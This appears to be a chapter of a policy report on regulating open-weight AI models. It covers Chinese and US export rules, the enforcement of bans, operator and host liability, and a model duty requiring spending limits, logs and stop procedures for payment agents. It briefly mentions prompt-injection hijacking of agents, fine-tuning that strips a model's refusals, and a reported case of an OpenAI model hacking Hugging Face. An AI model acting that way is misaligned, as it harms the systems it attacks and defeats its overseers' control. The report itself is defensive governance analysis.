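A ban on named models would be hard to write. The *National Law Review*'s July article reports that Alibaba's Qwen family is the base of roughly 40 per cent of new derivative models on Hugging Face. The United Arab Emirates built its K2 Think model on Qwen, Singapore moved its national model to a Qwen base, and Rio de Janeiro's city government has published a Qwen-based model. If the ban left out derivatives, anybody could evade it by fine-tuning a banned model slightly and uploading it under a new name. Including derivatives would forbid models made by friendly governments. The list would also need constant updating as new versions appear. Z.ai, for example, released GLM-5.2 in June and GLM-5.3 in August.

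Criminals would ignore the ban, so it could help only by moving law-abiding firms to safer models. A model's country of origin is a poor guide to its safety. The Chinese GLM-5.2 resisted the known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried on it, while an open Nvidia model did very badly in a different test. A government purchasing rule could instead require models to pass such a test, wherever they came from.

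### China's draft export catalogue

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) summarises the draft. Exporters would need a licence for the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model

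- took at least $10^{26}$ operations to train,
- has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- ranks in the world's top ten in certain capabilities when the export takes place.

Meeting any one of these tests is enough, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters but probably took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train. It would meet the parameter test but probably fail the compute test, so a law that required both would probably miss it.

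The ranking test is unusual because a model's status can change without anyone altering the model. If a developer waits three months, newer models may push its own out of the top ten, and it will no longer need a licence. The test therefore tracks China's competitive position more closely than it tracks how dangerous a model is, since a model ranked eleventh may still be capable of helping with an attack.

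Separate entries would ban some exports outright, including tools that generate malicious code and can attack critical infrastructure. A company also could not export a model trained on "core data", a Chinese legal category for the most sensitive information, and would need a licence to export one trained on "important data". The Beijing firm describes an exception where important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the total and the company meets several safety conditions.

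The draft exempts AI technology already in the public domain through open release or academic papers, which includes Kimi K3's published weights. The exemption does not cover unreleased weights, so a developer would need permission before releasing a covered model for the first time.

It is unclear how hard that permission will be to get. China's Commerce Ministry says that "automatic authorization" may be available for restricted technology that a company wants to open-source. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, describes this as immediate approval on filing. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) cites the analyst Alex Colville, who thinks it is uncertain what this means in practice. If approval is automatic, Beijing will be notified of each release but will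 have no veto. However, because the ministry would already receive every notice, it could later start refusing some of them without designing a new system.

One part of the package, already in force since 16 October, requires exporters to register before they transfer any listed technology. The Beijing firm's example of such a transfer is licensing model weights to a foreign user. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). The people running the account have an interest in making the registration system look quick, but two registrations within a week suggest that Beijing isn't trying to end open release.

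The consultation closed on 15 November. On 3 December, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the catalogue as a proposal.

Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent removed some hacking abilities from its Hy4 model before release, that Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and that Alibaba unveiled its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. The draft ban may have caused some of this. But Z.ai carried out security reviews before it released GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft appeared, and Alibaba might have kept its weights private to charge for access. Developers may also have wanted to avoid the kind of publicity DeepSeek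 received when the security company CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used one of its models against organisations in 14 countries.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' access through an API. The American order in June did nearly the opposite, stopping foreigners from using a model that never left Anthropic's servers. Beijing's motive appears to be mainly strategic, but its approach is more useful for safety because only the transfer of weights is irreversible.

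### Restricting chips before a model exists

Since 2022 American rules have kept the most advanced AI chips out of China, so Chinese companies rented time on such chips elsewhere. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers. Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, cloud companies were supposed to treat a request for computing as a warning sign if it was to help train a controlled model for a company from certain countries, but nobody enforced the rule.

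In November 2026 BIS issued an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public has commented on it. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides more than a set amount of computing to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo.

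The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the limit comes to

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{989 \times 16} \approx 760 \text{ chips}$$

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch for a similar threshold of about 750 chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low, because the Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice that amount as a low-volume order, without a licence.

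At 40 per cent of their top speed, a typical figure for large training runs, 750 chips perform about $3 \times 10^{17}$ operations per second. The table shows what a developer could do with them, using the estimates of training compute given earlier.

| Job | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 405B on 1,000 long examples | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | 7 minutes |
| Training the model underneath DeepSeek R1 | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ | 4 months |
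| Training Kimi K3 (estimated) | $1.5$ to $4.5 \times 10^{25}$ | 1.6 to 4.8 years |
| Reaching the US state threshold | $10^{26}$ | Nearly 11 years |

8-bit arithmetic might halve these times, because shorter numbers speed up training. Even so, a developer below the limit would struggle to train a frontier model from scratch, though it could still build something like R1 or fine-tune an existing model. The rule therefore affects future flagship models but not the dangerous versions that people can make from weights already in circulation.

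A company might try to rent 700 chips in each of five places. The rule adds together data centres that share resources and workloads, so five sites sharing one training run would probably count as a single group. The company could perhaps still use the sites separately for smaller jobs, such as experiments or answering customers. It can't avoid the rule by acting through a foreign subsidiary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the rule also covers customers who train or provide models for a restricted company, so the company can't pay somebody else to train the model either.

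Enforcement is realistic because large data centres are few, visible and expensive. National Law Review (2026) reports that exporters are expected to keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is based in the United States.

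A court might still strike down part of the rule. BIS had previously advised that selling computing power as a service was not an export, since the customer receives no goods, software or technology. It supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it power over such services, but Congress hasn't passed the bill. WilmerHale sees this history as a reason to doubt that BIS has the authority for everything in the rule. BIS maintains that the October 2023 rules already forbade much of the renting.

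The rule is poorly suited to reducing open-weight risk because BIS designed it for another purpose. It restricts Chinese companies equally whether they publish their weights or keep them private, and it does not restrict an American company that publishes a dangerous model.

### The first reports of delay

VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, reported some early claims about the rule's effects. Reuters reported on 26 November that GLM-5.5 was behind schedule. Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, had been expected to release it that month. One unnamed source thought the rule could delay the release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said that the gap between the company's major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing.

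These forecasts call for caution because they come from unnamed people and Reuters published them when the rule had been in force for one week. A developer that plans to release a flagship model in November has usually finished most of the training by then, so something else may have caused much of the existing delay. In guidance issued on 1 December, BIS gave some data centres that already serve Chinese companies until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission, so many of those customers may not have lost anything yet.

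US companies have been trying to stop Chinese developers from training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that this effort might have an effect sooner than limits on overseas chips, by slowing updates to existing models. He expects the chip limits to matter more for the first, most expensive stage of training a new flagship model. Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's improvement.

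The effect will also vary between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more than others on Nvidia chips abroad, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to use Chinese chips. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term, but thinks Chinese developers could become less vulnerable to such restrictions over time. If he is right, the rule gives defenders some extra months now but leaves Washington with less influence over models released in 2029 or 2030.

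A fair test would compare the release dates and measured abilities of models from companies that depended on chips rented abroad with those of models from companies that didn't. That comparison will mean little until well into 2027.

### Enforcing a ban on copies

Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, ask whether anyone could implement a ban if governments went further and outlawed a dangerous open model altogether.

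A ban on release doesn't prevent leaks like that of Meta's first LLaMA model. A strict law would make them rarer, because fewer outsiders would hold copies. But thieves would have more to gain from a model that is much more capable than LLaMA and that nobody can download legally.

Once a model is public, the government can order hosts to delete it. But if 1,000 people have saved the model and the authorities get 99 per cent of them to delete it, ten copies remain, any one of which is enough to distribute the model worldwide again. File-sharing networks need no central host, because users send pieces of the file to each other. Kimi K3's files total about 1.56 TB, which fits on a portable hard drive and takes about three and a half hours to download on a fast home connection of one gigabit per second. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, compressed to 118 GB, takes 16 minutes at the same speed.

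A host can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. But compressing the weights, or fine-tuning them for a single step, changes the hash. Researchers have methods for tracing a model's ancestry from its weights, which would help identify altered copies on a public site but don't work on an encrypted file on a private server.

A company in a country with a ban could also set up a subsidiary in a country without one, run the model there and send the results home. A law can hold the parent company responsible for its subsidiaries, as the November chip rule does. This would probably work on a large bank, but it works less well on a start-up whose founders are willing to move. A model running out of control in a country without a ban could harm people everywhere else, so a ban meant to prevent loss of control would have to be nearly worldwide. The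 United States, China, Russia and the EU would all have to agree to it quickly.

The remaining option is to punish possession. Many holders of a newly banned model, including hospitals and universities, would have downloaded it lawfully, and most of them would delete it if told to. Possession has no victim to report it and no outward sign, so the police would have to search private computers or inspect encrypted traffic to find the others. In the United States, such a law might also face free-speech objections. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined what it would take to prevent a similar danger almost perfectly. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and software would monitor the recordings for signs of trouble. Few people would accept such surveillance before a catastrophe, and they might not accept it afterwards either.

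Ordinary levels of enforcement have not stopped film and music piracy. Copyright owners have spent decades suing users, closing websites and lobbying for harsher penalties, but people can still find almost any popular film within minutes. Child sexual abuse material also remains available, even though it carries severe penalties in most countries and hardly anyone publicly defends it. Enforcement still reduces the supply of such material and lets hosts remove what they find.

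Large models are easier to keep from casual users than pirated films are, because anyone can play a film on a phone but only a well-equipped organisation can run Kimi K3. Partial enforcement, however, is less effective at preventing harm from models than losses from piracy. A studio loses roughly in proportion to the number of people who watch illegally, so it gains if enforcement deters half of them. With a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, one copy in the wrong hands might be enough for an attack. Halving the number of copies would make that less likely, but perhaps not by half, because the people who give up first are mostly those who never intended harm.

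A ban on copies is therefore more useful against common, repeated harms than against rare catastrophic ones. If hosts had to remove image models altered to produce abuse material, casual offenders would find fewer of them, and each offender deterred would reduce the harm. The same requirement would do little to stop a skilled group looking for one particular set of weights.

### Slow rules and fast models

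BIS published the Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025 and, after the US government decided not to enforce it, formally withdrew it on 19 November 2026, about 22 months later. Most estimates put open models some four to eight months behind closed ones, so open models could have closed a gap of that size roughly three to five times in that period. DeepSeek released R1, which changed many people's view of what open models could do, five days after the rule was published.

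Rules can take effect faster than this. The June letter took effect almost immediately, and China's registration duty began on the day the ministries announced it. Both governments used broad export powers they already had instead of waiting for new legislation. The drawback in the American case was secrecy. Anthropic's customers lost a service because of a letter they couldn't read, and other developers couldn't tell what would lead the government to send them one.

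Speed also depends on which government acts. If testers in London or Washington find a dangerous ability in an unreleased Chinese model, they can't issue an order that Moonshot or Z.ai must obey, and a new chip rule won't affect a model that has finished training. They can contact Beijing or warn the developer, as evaluators were in a position to do when they tested Kimi K3 before the planned release of its weights. Since October, the Chinese Commerce Ministry has had a register that may give it advance notice of a covered release. It could then ask for a delay if it agreed that the danger was real.

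## Placing duties on those who host and run open models

A law can let developers publish weights but require precautions from anyone who stores, serves or runs a powerful model. This combines the two measures, since operators get free, easy-to-use control tools and the law either requires or rewards their use. It also works whatever country the developer is in, because a firm in Lyon has to obey French law even if its model comes from Beijing.

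### Who can prevent what

dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues that people should answer for the choices they controlled. He compares AI with road safety. The government sets standards for cars and tests drivers, and it can take away a bar's licence. In many American states a victim can also sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer who later caused harm. Each rule applies to whoever could have acted at that point.

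To prevent harm, a party must be able to foresee it and stop it, and the parties in the open-weight chain differ in both abilities. The table adds the product builder, a company that builds a model into software for others to use.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change | A reasonable duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | Uploaded files and their descriptions | Whether a file stays up, and what its page says | Check origins, label altered models, remove illegal ones |
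| Compute provider | The customer's account, and how many chips it uses | Whether the customer keeps its machines | Check large customers' identities, cut off service on a lawful order |
| Product builder | The design of the software around the model | Default permissions, logs and approval steps | Ship narrow defaults and security updates |
| Operator | What its own agent does | Everything the agent can reach | Limit, monitor, log and be able to stop it |

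The principle lets a party escape responsibility by giving up control. A host that never checks its uploads doesn't know what they contain, and a developer loses most of its control when it publishes the weights. Legal duties therefore have to depend on what a party could have seen if it had looked, and what it controlled when it made its decision. The essay addresses the developer's case by making developers responsible for testing and for the decision to release.

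### What exists and what is only proposed

| Instrument | Who has the duty | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act duties in high-risk uses | Operators | Law, but applies from December 2027 |
| EU ban on AI systems for abusive sexual images | Product builders and operators | In force |
| EU Directive 2024/2853 on defective products | Product builders, and people who modify products | Covers products released after 9 December 2026 |
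| Negligence | Anyone who carelessly causes harm | Exists in national law |
| US federal liability for operators who modify models | Operators | Discussion draft |
| UK strict liability for software | Product builders | Consultation |
| Safe harbour for using control tools | Operators | Proposal |
| Purchasing and insurance conditions | Suppliers and policyholders | Possible by contract, without a new law |
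| Customer checks | Compute providers | Partly in the US chip-export rule |
| Removal of illegal files | Hosts | Law in the EU, once the host knows of the file |
| Labels on altered models | Hosts | Proposal |

### Operators under the AI Act

The AI Act calls operators "deployers" and gives them duties if they use AI for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list. They must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, according to the privacy association IAPP. After a serious incident, they must stop using the system and report to the provider, the company that supplied it. If they can't reach the provider, they must report directly to the authorities, according to the German engineering association VDE. Direct reporting would be useful with open models, because the last person to modify one may have used an anonymous account.

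These duties come close to legally requiring the use of control tools, but they start late. According to National Law Review, a July 2026 amendment postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, CMS reports.

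The EU AI Act's duties for deployers of high-risk systems leave out many risky agents. An agent that answers emails and issues refunds is not on the high-risk list, however much money it can move. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. But a company that builds its own recruitment system from downloaded weights probably becomes the system's provider as well as its deployer, which brings heavier duties to test and document it.

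The same amendment, European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), has since 2 December banned suppliers from releasing systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. It also bans systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The safeguards must withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification", but nobody yet knows whether cheap fine-tuning counts as a significant modification. If people get around the safeguards, the supplier must take corrective steps that are reasonable for the way it released the system, and the text mentions open-source releases as an example.

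An operator breaks the law only by using a system to make the forbidden images, so someone who runs an unprotected image model to draw landscapes does not break it. The rule combines a duty to build in safeguards with a ban on one use, and gives European hosts a clearer reason to remove models made for that use.

### Product liability

An operator or product builder outside the high-risk list may still have to pay for harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Under the directive, a person can claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost personal data if they show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage. They do not have to prove that anybody was careless.

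The directive excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. If a company builds such software into something it sells, the company, not the original maker, is liable for defects in that software. "Manufacturer" also includes anybody who develops a product for their own use, so a firm that assembles an agent from downloaded weights may well count as one. It is less certain whether the exclusion covers a large company that gives its weights away, because a licence like Llama's isn't fully open and a free product can still be commercial under the directive.

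People who alter a product can become liable as its manufacturer, and the directive is stricter about this than the AI Act's guidelines, which use a one-third compute test. Where other safety rules set no threshold, a change is "substantial" under the directive if it increases the risk and alters the product's performance or purpose in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment had not foreseen. Fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals clearly increases the risk. But any competent developer of an open model will have foreseen it, so the person who did the fine-tuning could argue that the change was not substantial, and courts will have to decide.

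Several provisions give companies a reason to use control tools:

- If the law requires a product to keep logs and it can't, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming an outsider who exploited a weakness in the product. This would probably apply to a stranger who hijacked an agent with a hidden instruction.
- Warnings don't make an otherwise defective product safe.
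- Courts judge a safety product partly by whether it prevented the harm it was meant to prevent. The directive's example is a smoke alarm, but a guard model is much the same kind of thing.

That last provision means that a company selling a guard takes on a legal risk that a volunteer publishing one does not.

The directive's biggest limitations are that it doesn't cover purely financial loss and that only individuals can claim. If an agent pays a fraudster 20,000 euros of its operator's money, the operator can't recover the money under the directive. An individual who loses only money also has to rely on other laws.

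A directive takes effect through national laws, and many countries are late in passing them. In June 2026, only Hungary had adopted one, and ten other member states had published drafts (Mondaq, *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*). On 4 December, five days before the deadline, Ireland had published no draft (Matheson, *The New EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Britain is further behind, as the Law Commission's final report on a proposal to treat software and AI as products is due in late 2027 (Legal 500, *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”*, 2026).

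### Proving carelessness

Claims that fall outside the directive mostly depend on proving negligence, meaning that somebody failed to take reasonable care. The European Commission had planned an AI Liability Directive to make this easier to prove but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). National courts will therefore decide what care an operator owes.

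In *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, law professor Weil explains why negligence cases against frontier developers are hard to win. The victim must show what reasonable care in training and containing a frontier model would be, even though developers themselves can't verify whether a model is aligned. The developer also holds most of the evidence. Weil thinks the company should be liable without proof of fault, as the keeper of a wild animal is.

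Reasonable care is much easier to define for the operator of a small agent. A judge doesn't need to understand alignment to see that an agent with unlimited access to a bank account should have had a spending limit. Identifying the operator may be harder. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the July attack but learned which models had carried it out only when OpenAI came forward. If the attack had come from a private copy of an open model, perhaps nobody would have come forward.

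In the United States, a discussion draft that Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026 would treat an operator that substantially modifies or deliberately misuses a product as a developer. Stone (2026) writes in *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* that the developer and the operator could both have to pay the full damages if both contributed to the harm. At the time, Stone wrote, the draft had not yet been formally introduced.

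### Rewarding operators who use the tools

A safe harbour shields someone from liability if they took specified precautions. Since 2018, Ohio has offered one for ordinary computer security: a business that follows a recognised standard has a defence if people sue it over a data breach. A similar rule could protect operators who use recognised control tools. (The phrase has other uses in this debate. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbour from competition law, for laboratories that agree to publish open-weight models regularly.)

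A badly designed safe harbour would favour weak tools. Suppose a firm expects to pay damages of $D$ a year without tools, and a tool prevents a share $e$ of the harm. Without a safe harbour, the tool saves the firm $eD$. With one, the firm also pays nothing for the remaining harm, so the tool saves it all of $D$. If $D$ is 5,000 euros, the savings are as follows.

| Tool | Saving without a safe harbour | Saving with a safe harbour |
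|---|---|---|
| Prevents 80% of harm | €4,000 | €5,000 |
| Prevents 30% of harm | €1,500 | €5,000 |

The safe harbour protects the firm equally whichever of the two tools it uses, so the firm will buy the cheaper one. If that tool is less effective, victims bear the extra losses. A law can reduce this problem by recognising only tools that pass a test and by making the firm repay direct losses in every case.

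Purchasing conditions are simpler. A public body that buys an AI service can require spending limits, logs and a stop procedure in the contract, and refuse to pay a supplier that doesn't provide them. This doesn't affect firms that sell nothing to public bodies, but it may persuade makers of popular software to build in the controls for all their customers.

Insurers can set similar conditions, and they have a reason to check that a customer's controls work because they pay the claims. But they need records of past losses to set a sensible price, and although these will accumulate for errors such as mistaken refunds, there are none for catastrophes that have never happened.

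### What hosts and compute providers can be asked to do

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal material it doesn't know about, but it must act once it knows. A law could also require hosts to state where each model came from and whether anyone has removed its safeguards. These labels would help firms avoid downloading an altered model by mistake. They would also give malicious users a list of models without safeguards, although such models are already easy to find. A host could reduce this problem by showing the label on the model's page without letting people search by it.

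A compute provider can check who its customers are, but it often can't tell what they are doing. Fine-tuning Llama 3 405B, as in the earlier example, takes about 85 chip-hours, so a customer could do it by renting 32 chips for less than three hours. The job would look like many harmless ones. Checks that apply only to heavy computing use would miss it, and checking every small customer would be expensive and intrusive.

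*The Open Weight Paradox* proposes building some of the checks into chips. The chips would keep signed records of large training runs, restrict the most capable models to approved machines, and regularly confirm their own compliance with the rules. A chip that failed to confirm this would lose some of its functions. The essay acknowledges that existing chips without these features would stay in use for years. Its record-keeping rule would probably also miss fine-tuning that uses little compute.

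### A duty for agents that can spend money

Suppose a firm runs an open-weight model as an agent that answers customers and pays refunds from the firm's account. A legislature could write the following duty, with amounts and deadlines that are only illustrations:

1. This duty applies to any business or public body whose AI agent can pay out more than 500 euros a day without a person approving each payment.
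2. The operator must give the agent only the access its task needs, and must limit the size of each payment and the total for each day. The agent must be unable to change these limits.
3. The operator must monitor the agent closely enough to notice unusual payments within one day.
4. The operator must keep a record of every action for at least six months, where the agent can't alter it.
5. The operator must be able to stop the agent and cancel all its access within 15 minutes. It must test this every six months, and whenever it changes the model or the agent's powers.
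6. An operator that proves it did all this, with controls that passed a recognised test or worked equally well in its own tests, pays no fine and is not liable for negligence. It must still repay direct losses. The protection ends if the operator knew of a fault and ignored it.

In the EU, the sixth clause couldn't block claims under the Product Liability Directive, because member states may not limit that liability. The clause could protect the operator only from fines and negligence claims.

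The limits provide most of the protection. The largest possible loss is roughly the daily limit multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices the problem. If the firm sets a limit of 1,000 euros and checks only on working days, an agent that goes wrong on Friday evening could lose about 3,000 euros by Monday. The third clause would therefore require the firm to check at weekends or switch the agent off.

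Inspectors should ask for evidence that a firm can't easily invent just before a visit. IAPP warns that teams often present an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, when the useful evidence is a named reviewer with authority to intervene and a stated trigger for doing so.

| Duty | Evidence to ask for | What isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | The limits set in the bank's or payment company's own system | An instruction telling the model not to overspend |
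| Monitor | The reviewer's name, the trigger for an alarm, and the last ten alarms with what happened next | An organisational chart |
| Log | Records for a day the inspector picks, which staff retrieve during the visit | A general policy on keeping data |
| Stop | A live demonstration, including an attempt to pay after the stop | A button on a screen |
| Safe harbour | Test results for the present model, tools and permissions | A certificate for last year's version |

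For the firm, the duty is useful and fairly cheap, and inspectors can enforce it.

The duty as drafted doesn't cover a hobbyist who runs the same agent at home. Extending it to private individuals would change little, since inspectors couldn't find them. If the agent wastes the hobbyist's own money, the loss falls mostly on the hobbyist, and the bank's ordinary limits may reduce it. Someone whose system the agent breaks into can sue if they can find out whose agent it was. Safe defaults in the software would protect hobbyists better than a legal duty.

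A cloud provider's duty should depend on what it sells. If it rents out bare machines, it can't monitor payments made by a customer's agent without reading that customer's data, but it can reasonably identify large customers and shut down a machine when a court or the customer asks. If it sells a finished agent that pays invoices, it designed the permissions and logs, and should share the duty of the firm that uses the agent.

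A criminal who runs an agent to steal money will ignore all six clauses. The duty might give prosecutors one more charge, but that won't do much to deter someone who already risks prison for fraud. The duty can still protect the criminal's targets. If a stranger hijacks a compliant firm's agent, the spending limit will restrict how much they can spend, and the logs may help the police.

### Objections to the duty

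Critics of AI regulation often say that compliance costs favour large companies. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), argued that if makers of general-purpose tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with good lawyers could make such tools. In *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya discusses the same complaint about Anthropic's proposals for mandatory testing. The firm thinks a capability threshold with an exemption for small developers is the right structure.

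Exempting small operators would be a mistake, though, because they include many of the careless ones whom the duty is meant to help. A five-person firm can also give an agent access to a lot of money. The draft instead bases the duty on the agent's power, and a small firm can avoid it by approving payments by hand. The complaint still has some force, because if the controls cost 5,000 euros a year, that is 1 per cent of revenue for a firm that takes in 500,000 euros and almost nothing for a multinational. Free tools and a free public testing service would narrow the gap.

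People can also follow any list of requirements without thinking about the risks. An article in Fortune (2026) argues against certifying AI systems only once, before use, because nobody can test a system with tools that don't exist yet or in every setting where it may end up. It recommends continuous safety management instead. The draft partly does this by requiring new tests when the model or its powers change. Inspectors could also plant a suspicious payment and see whether anybody notices. That takes more skill than working through a checklist, and if a government won't pay for skilled inspectors, they will only work through the checklist, even if the law requires more.

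A statute should describe what the controls must achieve and let an agency keep a list of recognised tools, because a law that named a particular tool, such as Llama Guard 4, would soon be out of date. Each listing could expire after a year unless the tool passed a new test, and operators could have perhaps three months to replace a tool that failed. The agency would have to guard against lobbying by tool makers, since a place on the list would be worth a lot of money.

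There is no good reply to the objection that private use stays invisible. A heavy duty could make things worse by encouraging people to hide what they run. *The Open Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 Gartner survey in which 69 per cent of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that their staff were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey wasn't about open models, but it shows how weak a rule can be even inside a company that has managers and can monitor its network. A light duty on visible businesses is worth having for the accidents it prevents, but it shouldn't count as a defence against people who operate in secret.

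### When one misuse could be catastrophic

The case for regulating use rather than models is strong for ordinary harms. The same model can write poems for one person and pay invoices for another, and only the second use needs a spending limit. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer, because the law punishes a person who hurts somebody with one but has no special rules for making hammers. Howard likewise wanted regulation to focus on high-risk applications, such as healthcare and critical infrastructure.

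This works for refund fraud because each case does limited damage. Courts can order repayment, other fraudsters may be deterred, and legislators can adjust the rules after the first cases. None of that would help much if one person used a model to start an epidemic, because the punishment would come too late and the culprit might not fear it. Governments control who can make and hold explosives and dangerous pathogens rather than rely on punishing their misuse.

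A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee made a similar point in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He said that some extreme risks come from the model itself, and that regulating uses one at a time would fail because nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model. Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes supervising large AI developers as companies, much as governments supervise banks, because rules on models or uses may miss the most distinctive dangers. Such supervision could improve a developer's decisions before it releases a model, but after an open release the supervisor could do far less than a bank's supervisor can.

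The essay on responsibility and control accepts an exception for catastrophic harm. It would let a government block a release if there were clear evidence that the model would make such harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, its author had seen no public evidence that any open model had crossed this line, but he thought one eventually would.

His two conditions are sensible, but the demand for clear evidence is harder to defend. If the best tests suggest a one in five chance that a model would let an amateur build a biological weapon, the evidence isn't clear, so the government would have to allow the release. Waiting for clear evidence is reasonable for an agent that issues refunds, because the operator can lower its spending limit the next day.

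## How the measures fit with norms of openness

Tools and laws for open models depend on cooperation from people who build and share open software. Many of them have firm views about what openness requires and will resist measures that conflict with those views, so whoever designs a measure needs to know which features they would object to.

### What the norms require

The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) gives ten criteria for a software licence, with a reason for each. A licence must not discriminate against any person or group, or stop anybody from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. The stated reason for the rule on fields is to keep commercial users in the community, and the annotation doesn't discuss dangerous uses.

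The criteria apply to licences, so they don't rule out legislation. The annotation gives the example of export controls, which a licence may remind users to obey but may not make part of its own terms. Someone who commits fraud with an open-source program can still go to prison, and the program remains open source.

The Open Source Initiative published a separate definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study and modify it, and to share it with or without changes. The developer therefore has to publish the weights, the complete training code, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most open-weight models don't come with all of this.

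A related norm in science is that others should be able to repeat and check published work. *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2020) notes that many leading conferences and journals expect authors to release code and models with their papers. Closed models make replication difficult because the company may change or retire a model before anyone repeats the experiment. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, worries that losing access to Chinese open models would be a big problem for research. Replication requires less openness than the Open Source Initiative does, though, because only some independent researchers need to have the model.

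Many users care most about controlling their own tools. A firm that runs a model on its own servers can keep the version it tested, and no supplier can raise the price, read its data or add new refusals. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights* compares people who own their AI to free yeomen, and people who use a company's AI on the company's terms to serfs.

### Licences that restrict use

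Some developers publish weights under licences that forbid certain uses. Contractor and colleagues proposed such licences in 2020 as a legally enforceable way to prevent irresponsible uses of AI. The best-known family is Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL). An OpenRAIL licence lets people use and share a model commercially for free but forbids certain uses. The initiative behind the family, also called Responsible AI Licenses, explains that these restrictions apply to every derivative too. Some developers write their own terms, such as Google's *Gemma Terms of Use*, which incorporate a separate policy on prohibited uses.

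These licences fail the criterion on fields of use, no matter how worthy their restrictions are. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) support RAIL but accept that it contradicts the open-source freedoms.

One practical reason to reject a licence that restricts use, even one that forbids malware, is that restrictions accumulate when people combine components. McDuff and colleagues run a website that builds a licence from 10 compulsory clauses and 15 optional ones, which allows $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ different lists of clauses. A company that built a product from 20 models might have to check 20 lists, each with slightly different wording.

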